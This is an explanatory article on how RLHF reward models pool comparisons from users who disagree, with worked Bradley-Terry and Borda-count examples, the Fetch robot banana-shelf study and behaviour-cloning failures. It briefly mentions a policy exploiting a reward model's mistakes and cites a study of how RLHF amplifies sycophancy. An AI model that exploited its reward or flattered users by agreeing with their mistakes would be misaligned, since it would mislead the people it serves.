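# What a single reward model learns from users who disagree

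## How a reward model is fitted, and what it assumes about its users

A reward model is a function that scores each thing an AI system might do, based on human judgements about which things are better. Developers of language models use one to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions, and roboticists use one to teach movements that are hard to specify in code. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It is useful because tone and safety have no single correct version to write out for a machine to copy, but people can usually tell which of two answers they like better, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey for statisticians.

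The people who compare the options often want different things, but most systems fit a single function to all their choices, giving each option one score for everybody. Researchers tend to say that such a function "averages" its users, a word that can mean several quite different results. The result depends on how the fitting procedure uses each choice.

### The two steps

Fitting a reward model starts with comparisons, in which a person sees a question and two candidate answers and picks one. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback on language models, in which a participant asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". The participant preferred GPT-4's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. Each training record consists of the question, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. In robotics, the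 two candidates are usually recordings of a movement.

Developers then fit the reward model to thousands of such records. For language systems, they usually take an existing language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts this network until the preferred responses tend to score higher than the rejected ones.

In the second step, the reward model takes the place of the people. The system's policy, the rule it uses to choose its behaviour, produces answers; the reward model scores them; and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, because without it the policy can end up exploiting the reward model's mistakes. The policy cannot learn anything about the users that the scores do not reflect.

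A newer method, direct preference optimisation, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. But Liu and colleagues note that it keeps the same assumption about how scores produce choices.

### From choices to scores

That assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If options A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the chance that a person picks A is

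P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every option changes nothing. If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being preferred. If A scores 1 point higher, its chance is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%, and if it scores 3 points higher, its chance is 95%.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) derives the formula from errors of perception. Each option has a true score, but a person perceives that score plus a random error and picks whichever option looks better. If the errors follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the result is exactly this formula. The derivation assumes that all the randomness comes from one person's errors in perceiving one set of scores.

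To fit the scores, developers look for the values under which the recorded choices are most probable. This is the method of maximum likelihood, and in practice it means minimising a loss:

loss = the average, over all comparisons, of −log P(winner over loser)

If the current scores put A one point above B, the loss on the next comparison is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the person picks A, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, about four times as much, if she picks B. If A wins sixty of a hundred such comparisons and B wins forty, a difference of 1 gives an average loss of 0.71, slightly worse than the 0.69 from scoring the two options equally. The loss is lowest, at 0.67, when the difference is log(60/40), or about 0.41, where the formula predicts a 60% chance for A. For any single pair fitted alone, the fitted difference is the logarithm of the odds in the data.

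### Noise and disagreement

A 60/40 split can come from noise, where people share one set of wishes but choose inconsistently because they are tired, misread an answer or find the two options nearly equal. It can also come from disagreement, where people with different wishes each choose quite consistently. The table compares an extreme case of each.

| | Noise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who is choosing | 100 people who all slightly favour A and pick it 60% of the time | 60 people who always pick A and 40 who always pick B |
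| Expected choices of A in the data | 60 | 60 |
| Fitted difference in score | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| One person, asked ten more times | about six choices of A | ten choices of A, or none |
| Best chance of matching a user's choice, user unknown | 60% | 60% |
| Best chance of matching a user's choice, user known | 60% | 100% |

The last two rows apply a game that Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind, describe in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*. A player picks an answer, then a randomly drawn user makes a choice, and the player scores if the two match. Letting the player see the user first makes no difference in the noise column but removes every failure in the disagreement column. A pooled reward model always scores answers without information about the user, and Barreto and colleagues compare this to assuming one imaginary user whose preferences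 are the population's average. That average is 60% in both columns. The variance between users is zero under noise and 0.24 under disagreement, but the fitting never uses it.

The reward function takes a question and an answer as inputs, but not the person's identity. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, point out that developers combine the choices anonymously, which makes the rater's identity one kind of "hidden context", their term for anything that affects a choice without reaching the reward model. If two populations produce the same hundred records, every candidate function has the same loss on both, so the fitting must return the same scores. A million more records would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.41 gap between the scores of A and B. Patterns across many different pairs can sometimes reveal a mixed population,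 but a function with one score per option cannot represent that information. The model therefore attributes the spread in the data to errors of perception, its only random part, and treats the forty people who wanted B as people who wanted A and chose B by mistake.

Barreto and colleagues ask only that a non-identifying number be added to each record to show which choices came from the same rater. They observe that this information already existed when the data were collected. With several choices per rater, the two columns of the table can be told apart.

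Researchers treated disagreement as error before RLHF existed. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of how language researchers handle conflicting labels, describes a family of models that assume each item has one hidden correct label and attribute every other label to unreliable annotators or difficult items. That assumption is reasonable when annotators judge whether a photograph shows a cat, but much less so when they judge whether a joke is funny. *NUTMEG* (2025) places annotators in subpopulations and allows each subpopulation its own answer, while still trying to filter out careless labels.

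Even work on "heterogeneous" feedback may still assume that raters share one ranking of the options. In the uncertainty paper by Liu and colleagues, raters differ by a multiplier on the score difference. When the true difference is 1, a rater with a multiplier of 2 picks the better option 88% of the time and one with a multiplier of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time, so both have the same favourite. A person who consistently wanted the other option would need a negative multiplier, which the paper interprets as non-expert or even adversarial behaviour. The model can therefore represent such a person only as a bad judge of what everyone else wants.

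Agreement rates do not show how much of the spread in real data is disagreement rather than noise. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) collects figures of 63% to 77% from early language-model projects, and either column of the table could produce such figures. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence. It examines the individual labels behind two datasets, MultiPref (10,000 pairs with four raters each) and HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs with three to five). The researchers set aside pairs on which raters saw only ties or slight differences. Raters still split over the better answer in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. After reading samples of these pairs, the researchers traced more than three quarters of the disagreements to causes such as the length or complexity of the answers,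 or an ambiguous request. This sorting involves judgement, and three of the researchers who independently sorted the same examples agreed only moderately. Still, the sorting would have to be very wrong for simple noise to be the main explanation.

### What "unimodal" means

Robotics papers call a reward "unimodal" when a single reward function, shared by everyone, lies behind all the feedback. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with a "multimodal" reward, where the feedback comes from a mixture of several reward functions, each with its own share of the data. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) applies the same terms to language models. One person can supply two of the reward functions in a mixture, since a driver who is usually timid may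 drive aggressively when late.

In statistics a mode is a peak, but a "unimodal reward" in robotics is a single reward function with one consistent ranking, however many peaks it has. The thesis *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) illustrates the difference with a car that turns left while a truck hides the oncoming traffic. The driver can accelerate and clear the junction, or brake hard, but anything in between ends in a collision. A single driver may well rank accelerating first, braking second and the collision last. Her reward function has two peaks with a valley between them, but it is still unimodal. The data become multimodal when a second driver ranks braking above accelerating.

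Suppose developers pool comparisons from equal numbers of each type of driver. Half the comparisons between the two safe manoeuvres favour each one, so they get equal scores. Every driver prefers both to the collision, so it gets a much lower score. If the fitted function is flexible enough, it has a peak at each safe manoeuvre. Fitting one function to everyone therefore does not by itself give the highest score to an action between the two.

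The expectation that a pooled reward model averages its users seems to come partly from imitation learning, in which a system copies demonstrated actions directly. A policy fitted to a mixture of hard braking and hard acceleration can produce a middling action that neither driver would take, and the thesis cites an experiment in which imitating such a mixture failed. Poddar and colleagues draw the same analogy when they write that a pooled reward model averages its users. But comparisons can contain information that demonstrations lack, because people can be shown the middling action and reject it.

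### Three outcomes called averaging

People sometimes use "averaging" to mean a compromise. The fitted function peaks at an option between the users' favourites that nobody ranks first, and the policy selects that option. The analogy with imitation suggests this outcome, which in the driving example would be the collision.

The fitted reward function can also be flat. In an example from Poddar and colleagues, some users want detailed answers and others want concise ones, and the pooled model rates the two kinds as equally likely to be chosen. Its scores carry no information about the choice, and they don't favor an answer in between. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, the best policy under the penalty in the second step gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(score / τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty. Equal scores therefore leave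 the policy's starting proportions of detailed and concise answers unchanged.

The function may also favor the larger group. In the 60/40 example, A leads by only 0.41, but the second step can turn this small margin into a strong preference for A. A policy that starts out evenly divided between A and B ends up giving A 60% of the time with τ at 1, and 98% of the time with τ at 0.1. With no penalty, it never gives B. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns of this case, in which the majority wins. Sampling in proportion to the votes is not much of a solution. Barreto and colleagues observe that, with a 51/49 split, it replaces a minority that is always unhappy with a whole population that is unhappy about half the time.

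Developers often reduce the raters' answers on each pair to a majority vote before fitting, which can strengthen the lean towards the majority by turning a 60/40 split into 100/0. The loss then keeps falling as the gap between the scores for A and B grows, without ever reaching a minimum. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict scores from 1 to 5, using HelpSteer2 labels combined across raters. It separated the two answers by an average of 1.57 points where the raters agreed and 1.22 where they split. Their models trained on every individual label still gave divisive pairs score differences similar to those of agreed pairs. The arithmetic for a single pair would not predict this, perhaps partly because a network has to score answers it has never seen from features they share with others.

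These outcomes call for different remedies, so the cases that follow are best sorted by outcome. With only two options, a pooled function can score both equally or favor the larger group's choice, but it cannot favor a compromise, which would require at least a third option. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with several options, the order of the fitted scores follows a voting rule called the Borda count. An example with two users and three options is enough to show this.

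## Two users and three options, worked by hand

Three options lie on a line at −1, 0 and 1, such as a short, a medium and a long answer to the same question. User 1 likes −1 best and user 2 likes 1 best. Each user supplies half the data, and every pair of options appears equally often. Whether the compromise, option 0, gets the highest score depends on how each user chooses between the two options they like less, and on which reward functions the developers allow.

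### Consistent users and noisy users

Suppose each user always picks the option nearer to her favourite. User 1 picks −1 over both 0 and 1, and 0 over 1. User 2 makes the opposite choice in every pair. Each pair therefore splits 50/50, so the log odds are zero and the fitted reward is the same for all three options, even though the compromise, 0, is both users' second choice.

If the users are noisy, each follows the Bradley-Terry model with her own reward, equal to minus the squared distance from her favourite. User 1, whose favourite is −1, gives option −1 a reward of 0, option 0 a reward of −1 and option 1 a reward of −4. Offered 0 or −1, she gives up one point of reward by taking 0, so she takes it 27% of the time. User 2, whose favourite is 1, gives option 0 a reward of −1 and option −1 a reward of −4, so she takes 0 95% of the time. The pooled rate is the average of the two, 61%. By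 symmetry, 0 also beats 1 61% of the time, and the ends still split evenly. A single reward that puts 0 ahead of both ends by log(0.611/0.389), or 0.45, reproduces all three rates exactly, so here the pooled reward does peak between the users' favourites.

Noisy users with different values give the opposite result. Suppose each user values her favourite option at 1 and the other two at 0. When the choice is between 0 and −1, user 1 picks 0 with probability 27%, as before, but user 2 values both equally and picks 0 half the time. The pooled rate for 0 is 38%, so the learned reward function has a peak at each end, 0.47 higher than the middle.

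These cases differ in how each user's loss grows along the line. Call the increase in loss from her favourite to the middle the first step, and the increase from the middle to the far end the second. The middle beats an end more than half the time exactly when the second step is larger than the first. The steps are 1 and 3 with squared distance, and 1 and 0 when each user values only her favourite. If the loss grows in proportion to distance, both steps are 1 and the reward is flat again, even though the users are noisy.

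The compromise wins in the squared-distance case because users choose more consistently when their preferences are stronger. User 2 prefers the middle to the far end three times as strongly as user 1 prefers her favourite to the middle, so user 2's choices are less noisy. Reducing the noise can shrink this difference in consistency. If every reward difference is tripled, both users choose almost deterministically, and the middle's lead falls from 0.45 to 0.09.

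### When the form of the reward decides

So far each option could take any score. Developers often restrict the reward to a family of functions, because a restricted function needs less data and can score options that nobody compared. Suppose they take the choices of the users who value only their favourites, and insist that the reward have the form

r(x) = −(x − c)²

where c, the position of the peak, is the only number to fit. The score difference between 0 and −1 is then 1 + 2c, the difference between 0 and 1 is 1 − 2c, and the difference between 1 and −1 is 4c. The loss is a convex function of c, meaning that it has a single valley, and the symmetry of the data gives c and −c the same loss. The bottom of the valley must be at c = 0.

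The fitted reward now peaks at 0, and it predicts that 0 will beat an end 73% of the time, when 0 actually wins only 38% of these comparisons. Its average loss is 0.85, worse than the 0.69 from scoring all three options equally, while the unrestricted two-peaked reward reaches 0.68. A developer who looked only at the location of the peak might conclude that the users wanted a compromise, but would notice the problem after checking the fit against a constant reward.

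Under this form, any data that treat the two ends alike give c = 0. That includes data from the drivers in the previous section, who all ranked braking and accelerating above the collision in between. If 0 is the collision, the best fit gives it the highest reward even when every user rejects it every time. Adding a parameter w, so that r(x) = −w(x − c)², fixes this example if w can be negative, because the curve can then turn upside down. The choices of the users who each value only their favourite then give w = −0.47 and the correct two peaks. If w cannot be negative, the best fit is w = 0, a flat reward.

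Adding adjustable numbers does not remove the danger in general. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of voting theory applied to AI training, presents a theorem by Ge and colleagues about rewards that are weighted sums of an option's features, with every weight free to vary. For some sets of options and users, the fitted reward ranks option B above option A although every user prefers A. Fitting a comparison well requires a wide enough margin between the two scores as well as the right order, and one set of weights has to produce all the margins. The fit can therefore rank a unanimous pair wrongly in order to better fit pairs that are more numerous or whose features differ more. A large neural network has far more freedom than the curve above, but the scores it gives to different answers are still linked.

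### When one user supplies more of the data

If the users are consistent again but user 1 supplies 60% of the comparisons, then −1 beats 0, −1 beats 1, and 0 beats 1, each 60% of the time. The fitted scores for −1, 0 and 1 are 0.27, 0 and −0.27, so the majority's favourite comes first and the minority's comes last. The table shows the results so far, with scores shifted so that the middle option always has zero.

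| Users and permitted reward | 0 beats −1 | 0 beats 1 | −1 beats 1 | Scores at −1, 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick the nearer option; any reward | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0, 0, 0 |
| Noisy, loss grows with squared distance; any reward | 61% | 61% | 50% | −0.45, 0, −0.45 |
| Noisy, value only their favourite; any reward | 38% | 38% | 50% | 0.47, 0, 0.47 |
| Noisy, value only their favourite; reward must be −(x − c)² | 38% | 38% | 50% | −1, 0, −1 |
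| Always pick the nearer option, 60/40 split; any reward | 40% | 60% | 60% | 0.27, 0, −0.27 |

The majority's preferred option does not always get the highest score. When the noisy users' losses grow with squared distance, 0 still scores highest if user 1 supplies 60% of the data, and −1 overtakes it only when user 1 supplies just over 70%. The same can happen with the consistent users if the reward is restricted to the form −(x − c)². Fitted to their 60/40 choices, it peaks at c = −0.15, so 0 scores well above −1 even though the users chose −1 over 0 more often.

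### Why the order follows the Borda count

In every unrestricted row of the table, the scores rank the options by Borda count, which is the share of comparisons an option wins, averaged over all the options it could face. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed this rule for elections in the eighteenth century. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if developers sample pairs uniformly, have unlimited data and place no restriction on the reward, then one option scores higher than another exactly when its Borda count is higher.

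The proof starts from the loss. Write p(a, c) for the share of choices between a and c that go to a, and P(a over c) for the share that the fitted scores predict. When a wins a comparison, the loss falls if r(a) rises, at a rate of 1 − P(a over c). When a loses, the loss grows if r(a) rises, at a rate of P(a over c). Weighting the first by p and the second by 1 − p leaves a net upward pull on r(a) of p(a, c) − P(a over c). At the minimum these pulls cancel for every option a:

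sum over c of P(a over c) = sum over c of p(a, c)

Each option's total predicted wins therefore equal its total actual wins, though the two may differ against a particular opponent. In the 60/40 example, the fitted scores predict that option −1 will beat option 0 in 57% of comparisons and option 1 in 63%. The actual figures are both 60%, which is the average of the two predictions.

The remaining step, in the short version that Halpern and colleagues give, is to let every option also play itself and tie, which adds one half to both sides. The left side is then the same function for all options,

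F(t) = sum over all options c of 1 / (1 + exp(−(t − r(c))))

evaluated at t = r(a), and the right side is a's Borda count times the number of options. Each term of F grows with t, so F does too. A higher Borda count can only come from a higher score, and a higher score always produces a higher Borda count.

If some option wins every comparison, the loss keeps falling as that option's score rises, so it never reaches a minimum. Siththaranjan and colleagues guarantee a minimum by adding a small penalty on the squares of the scores. The penalty adds another increasing term to F, so the order of the options stays the same. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) repeats the proof without the penalty. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation between predicted and actual wins to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

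The theorem determines the order of the scores but not the distances between them, and that order can differ from the order of users' average satisfaction. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated data with options spread between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, every user valued an option at its position. Above 0.8, half the users valued it at twice its position and the other half valued it at zero. The Borda count rises to about 0.9 just below 0.8 and drops to about 0.45 just above it. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count, so a reward of this kind gives lower scores to options that divide people.

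Halpern and colleagues describe this as a general leaning of the Borda count towards options that nobody strongly objects to, and they report the old complaint that it favours the bland. But with the two consistent users above, the middle option only ties with the two ends, because it is second on both lists and each end is first on one and last on the other. A broadly acceptable option can still beat a majority's favourite. Siththaranjan and colleagues constructed an example in which 60% of users rank three options A, B, C, another 30% rank them B, C, A, and the last 10% rank them C, B, A. A beats each rival 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and C 90% of the time, for an average of 65%, so the pooled reward puts B first. If the developers reduce each pair to a majority vote before fitting, A wins both its contests and ranks first. Halpern and colleagues identify that procedure with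 a different voting rule, Copeland's, which counts majority contests won.

### Which pairs get compared

Uniform sampling matters only when the scores cannot match the data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that the fit minimises the mismatch between predicted and actual choice rates, weighting each pair by how often it appears. If some set of scores matches every rate exactly, the mismatch is zero whatever the weights. The three unrestricted fits with a 50/50 split match every rate, so comparing −1 with 1 ten times as often as the other pairs would not change them. In the 60/40 example, no set of scores can match every rate. Scores that give −1 a 60% chance against 0, and 0 a 60% chance against 1, must give −1 a 69% chance against 1, but the actual rate is 60%. The fit has to compromise between the pairs,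 and pairs with more data have more influence on the result.

For language models, the candidates usually come from a model that produces some answers more often than others. If the developers draw both answers in a comparison independently from such a model, the theorem still holds, but the Borda count becomes the chance of beating an answer drawn from that model. In the A, B, C example, B leads when all three are equally common, because B beats C more often than A does. If C makes up less than a quarter of the candidates, A leads, even though the users haven't changed. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) concludes more generally that a fitted reward depends on the policy that generated its training data.

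Paraphrases have a similar effect. If we add one near-copy of A that every user ranks equal to A, and compare all pairs equally often, A ties with B. A second near-copy puts A ahead. Halpern and colleagues consider this a natural hazard for language models, which can produce the same answer in many wordings. They describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many similar alternatives, but someone then has to decide how close two answers must be to count as similar.

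The developers' choice of options can even break the tie between the two consistent users. If they add options at −3, −2, 2 and 3 and still compare every pair equally often, option 0 wins 75% of its comparisons and each user's favourite wins 71%, so the pooled reward peaks in the middle. This assumes that users split evenly when two options are equally near. Option 0 never loses to the options at −3 and 3, but user 1's favourite, at −1, sometimes loses to the option at 3 because both are equally far from user 2.

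If the developers pick the pairs by hand, an option's win rate may no longer determine its rank. Suppose they compare A with B and B with C equally often, and never A with C. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B, and B wins 90% of its comparisons with C, so B wins 65% of its comparisons overall. Scores can match both head-to-head rates exactly if A is log(60/40), or 0.41, above B, and B is log(90/10), or 2.2, above C. A then ranks first despite its lower win rate. Each option's predicted wins still equal its actual wins, but the options now face different opponents, so no single increasing function F links all the scores to all the win rates.

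### From scores to behaviour

The policy's starting point matters most when the scores are flat. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a study of why trained models agree with users' mistakes, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse two ways of using a reward. One is the penalised training of the previous section, which keeps the starting proportions when all scores are equal. The other, best-of-N, draws N candidates from the starting policy and returns the one with the highest score. With a flat reward all N candidates tie, so breaking the tie at random also keeps the starting proportions. In training without a penalty, any behaviour maximises a flat reward, so a system that must settle on one option may end up at either end or in the middle for reasons unrelated to the users.

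When the two ends have equal scores above the middle's, optimisation favours the ends, but the choice between them is arbitrary. Suppose the users value only their favourites and the policy starts with a third of its probability on each option. If it draws four candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, it returns the middle only when all four are the middle, about 1% of the time. Penalised training with a penalty strength of 0.1 leaves the middle with less than 0.5% of the probability and splits the rest evenly between the ends. A system that always gives the same answer has to pick one end, so half the users get the option they like least or one tied for least.

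If user 1 supplies just 51% of the data, −1 scores about 0.02 higher than 1, and a policy that maximises the reward gives −1 every time. Munos and colleagues construct an example with three types of user in nearly equal numbers, where a slight change in the shares switches the reward-maximising policy entirely from one answer to another. They propose training the policy to win direct comparisons against any rival policy, which in this example yields a near-even mixture of answers that shifts gradually with the shares.

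None of this has averaged any actions. Imitation learning does, when it fits a policy to demonstrations by squared error, a method called behaviour cloning. Imagine drivers who meet an obstacle in the road. Half steer left, at −1, and half steer right, at 1. If the policy outputs a single steering angle m, its average squared error is

½(m + 1)² + ½(m − 1)² = m² + 1

which is smallest at m = 0, straight into the obstacle. If 60% of the drivers steer left, the best output is −0.2, the mean again, and still probably a crash.

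The same failure has occurred in experiments. In *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023), researchers recorded 100 demonstrations of a robot pushing a block past an obstacle, half on each side. Behaviour cloning learned to push the block forward into the obstacle, while a controller that learned which states were close to the goal and moved towards them went round it. In *ABC* (2022), a simulated agent had to head for one of two corners, with 1,000 demonstrations for each. Behaviour cloning on the combined data output roughly the mean action and earned no meaningful reward.

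A policy can avoid this by choosing a side before it chooses an angle. In *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compute the possible passages around nearby obstacles from geometry, train one network to select a passage and train another to steer through it. The second network still uses squared error, but averaging does much less harm when all the actions being averaged belong to the same passage. In simulation, the combined policy succeeded in 96.5% of cases with familiar numbers of obstacles and 95.2% on new maps. Four other methods of learning from recorded data reached at most 43% and 20%. Averaging cannot explain the whole gap, because the new policy also received geometric information that the others lacked. A simple rule that used the same passages without any learning reached 79% and 67%.

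A policy that can output only one central action, with a fixed random spread around it, may have trouble with two reward peaks even when the reward model scores the obstacle below both detours. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) examines such a policy on demonstrations that pass a tree on either side. Ordinary imitation heavily penalises the policy for missing anything the demonstrators did, so the best policy straddles both routes and frequently hits the tree. Reversing the comparison penalises the policy for doing anything the demonstrators did not do, and it then always goes left or always goes right, depending on where training starts.

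Maximising reward minus the penalty is equivalent to minimising the reversed mismatch between the policy and the ideal one, which is the starting policy reweighted by exp(score / τ). A limited policy therefore tends to settle on one peak, but a wide enough spread can still put it in the middle. Suppose the reward consists of two equal bell-shaped peaks at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the policy's actions have a standard deviation of 0.9 around its centre. Even without a penalty, the centre that earns the most reward on average is 0, because from there the actions reach both peaks. If the policy's standard deviation falls to 0.5, the best centre moves to about 0.96 or −0.96.

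## A robot, a banana and three shelves

A compromise is most worrying when the middle option is a physical place where something can go wrong. Myers and colleagues built their paper on multimodal rewards around such a case. A Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, has to put a banana on one of three shelves. The middle shelf is the usual place for fruit, but it is full, so the robot may knock other fruit off. The top shelf has some room but holds cooked meals. The bottom shelf has plenty of room but usually holds toys.

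People can sensibly disagree about which shelf the banana belongs on. One person might choose the top shelf to keep food away from toys, and another might choose the bottom because it has the most space. Myers and colleagues expect a robot with one reward for both people to fail, because the data contain inconsistent preferences, but they don't specify which shelf it would choose. Given the layout, the middle shelf seems likely, because it is halfway between the two favourites. It is also the only shelf where the robot is likely to drop something, so each user might prefer the other's favourite. Whether the robot would choose the middle shelf depends on how the pooled reward represents a shelf and on which shelf each user likes second best.

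### Fitting two rewards to anonymous rankings

The researchers recorded 351 movements of the real robot, one for every combination of three shelves, three speeds, three grasp points on the banana and thirteen places on a shelf. They describe each movement by 13 numbers, called features, and assume that a user's reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(movement) = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + … + w₁₃ × feature₁₃

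Learning what a user wants then means learning her thirteen weights.

A user watches six recordings and ranks them from best to worst. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to lists, treats the ranking as a series of choices. The user picks her favourite of the six, with probabilities proportional to exp(R), then her favourite of the remaining five, and so on. The probability of the ranking is the product of the probabilities of these picks. If all six movements have the same reward, each of the 720 possible orders is equally likely.

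With two users, the algorithm does not know who produced a ranking, so it adds up both possibilities:

P(ranking) = α × P₁(ranking) + (1 − α) × P₂(ranking)

Here α is the first user's share of the answers, P₁ uses the first user's weights, and P₂ uses the second user's. A ranking that is likely under P₁ and very unlikely under P₂ mostly affects the first set of weights. The developers have to choose the number of reward functions in advance. They use rankings because pairwise choices may not be enough to separate the users.

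The algorithm uses Bayesian inference, starting from a prior in which every weight follows a normal distribution around zero and all shares are equally likely. It multiplies this prior by the probability of each observed ranking. The resulting distribution has no simple formula, so the algorithm samples from it with a random walk called Metropolis-Hastings. Each step proposes a small change to the weights, always accepts it if the new weights are more probable, and sometimes accepts it if they are less probable. The researchers run 100 walks of 200 steps and keep only the end of each, because a single long walk can spend too much time near one solution.

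The algorithm also uses the samples to choose the next question. It looks for six movements whose ranking would provide the most information about the weights and shares. The samples tend to predict different rankings for these sets, each with some confidence. Six nearly identical movements would make a poor question, because the user would be unsure of the order too.

The fit produces two sets of weights and a share, but these do not determine where the robot should put the banana. Someone still has to tell the robot which user it is serving or give it a rule for serving both.

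### Where a single reward would put the banana

Myers and colleagues code the shelf as three indicators. A movement to the top shelf has a 1 for "top" and a 0 for the other two, and each indicator has its own weight. A single linear reward can therefore score the three shelves in any order and with any gaps. The coding doesn't place the middle shelf between the other two, so high scores for the top and bottom don't raise the middle shelf's score.

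The outcome then depends on the users' full rankings. The table shows what a single Plackett-Luce reward learns from two users who always rank consistently, if each question shows one movement per shelf, identical except for the shelf. These figures are calculated from the model, not taken from the experiment.

| User 1's ranking | User 2's ranking | Share of answers | Result for the single reward |
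|---|---|---|---|
| top, bottom, middle | bottom, top, middle | 50/50 | top and bottom tie, middle far below |
| top, bottom, middle | bottom, top, middle | 60/40 | top leads bottom by 0.41, middle far below |
| top, middle, bottom | bottom, middle, top | 50/50 | middle leads both by 0.35 |
| top, middle, bottom | bottom, middle, top | 60/40 | top and middle tie, bottom 0.69 below |

If both users rank the middle shelf last because of the falling fruit, the pooled reward is also lowest for that shelf, as it was for the collision that both drivers ranked last. The robot then avoids the middle shelf, so the fruit doesn't fall.

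When users give rankings, the middle shelf wins only if both rank it second. The same users' pairwise choices would instead produce a three-way tie, with each pair split 50/50, as in the hand calculation. In a ranking, the middle shelf always loses the first pick, among three shelves, and always wins the second, between the remaining two. With equal scores, the model would predict that it wins a third of the first picks and half of the second, or 0.83 picks per ranking. It wins one, so the fit raises its score. Showing two movements from each shelf increases its lead from 0.35 to 0.45. The middle shelf is a compromise rather than the disaster the story suggests, because although neither user ranks it first, each has said she prefers it to the other's favourite.

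The compromise can also be the top shelf. If one user ranks the shelves middle, top, bottom and the other ranks them bottom, top, middle, the same calculation puts the top shelf first by 0.35. The result depends on an option's position in the users' rankings, not its height on the wall.

Another feature records whether the robot avoided dropping anything. If both users dislike drops, their feedback pushes this feature's weight in the same direction, and pooling preserves that agreement. Developers could still create the feared result by coding the shelf as a height and requiring the reward to have a single peak, as in the restricted fit of the hand calculation.

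Unlike the choice of shelf, speed, grasp point and position on the shelf are quantities on a scale. For each such quantity y, the researchers include both y and y(1 − y), so the reward can follow a parabola with either a peak or a valley between the ends. A parabola can pass through any three scores, so the reward can fit any scores for the three speeds and the three grasp points, as it can for the shelves, but it can't fit every pattern of scores for positions along a shelf. Suppose one user wants the banana a quarter of the way along the shelf, another wants it three quarters of the way along, and each is indifferent between all other places. The correct pooled reward has two peaks, which a parabola cannot have. If the users compare five evenly spaced places, the fitted parabola peaks at the centre of the shelf. In this case the robot does put the banana between the places the two users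 wanted, where neither asked for it, but this does no harm.

A weighted sum can also combine one user's wishes about the shelf with another's wishes about speed. Suppose user 1 gives 3 points to the top shelf and 1 point to a slow movement, while user 2 gives 3 points to a fast movement and 1 point to the bottom shelf. If both choose noisily between pairs, a fast movement to the top shelf beats a slow one to the top or a fast one to the bottom 61% of the time each, and a slow one to the bottom 88% of the time. The pooled reward therefore ranks the fast movement to the top shelf first, although each user ranks it second. Each user gets 3 of her 4 possible points, which seems fair.

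Features without the extra y(1 − y) term can push a robot towards extremes instead. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* describes a mini-golf experiment in which a Fetch robot hit a ball towards eight targets and could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. Ten people each assigned the targets scores from 2 to 9 and then answered pairwise questions. A reward that is linear in speed and angle is always highest at the edge of the permitted range, so it cannot favour a target in the middle over all the others. After 15 well-chosen questions per method, people gave the linear reward's best shot an average rating of 3.4 out of 9, against 6.9 for a more flexible reward. Each reward was learned from one person, so the low rating came from the restricted form of the reward and not from disagreement between people.

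### What the simulations measured

To compare fitting one reward function with fitting two, Myers and colleagues simulated 100 pairs of users with randomly drawn weights and shares. Each pair answered 15 randomly chosen ranking questions. The researchers measured the squared distance between the fitted and true weights. With two reward functions, this error fell as the pairs answered more questions. With one, the median error stayed roughly constant, and the average rose erratically. The researchers attribute the rise mostly to pairs whose weights were far apart.

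This measure makes a single reward look bad almost by definition. It is the sum of the squared distances from the reward's weights to each of the two users' weights, and no single set of weights can be close to two very different sets. The sum is smallest at the average of the users' weights, where it equals half the squared distance between them. If each user has eight weights drawn from the prior, that minimum is 8 on average, while setting every weight to zero gives an average error of 16.

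A robot can reasonably maximise the average of the two users' weights. This average gives each movement the mean of the two users' rewards, so maximising it selects the movement with the highest average reward for the pair. The robot could have a large error on the simulation's measure and still do as well, by that average, as any single behaviour can. The simulation shows that one set of weights cannot describe two people who disagree, but not that the resulting behaviour would be bad for them.

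In a smaller experiment in the paper's appendix, the researchers created mixtures of five reward functions over artificial options and fitted one, three, five or seven functions to simulated users' answers. They scored each fit by how well it predicted new rankings, which is a fairer test of a single reward. Fits with five and seven functions did best, and only the single reward did significantly worse. But the simulated users followed the Plackett-Luce formula exactly, and real people may not.

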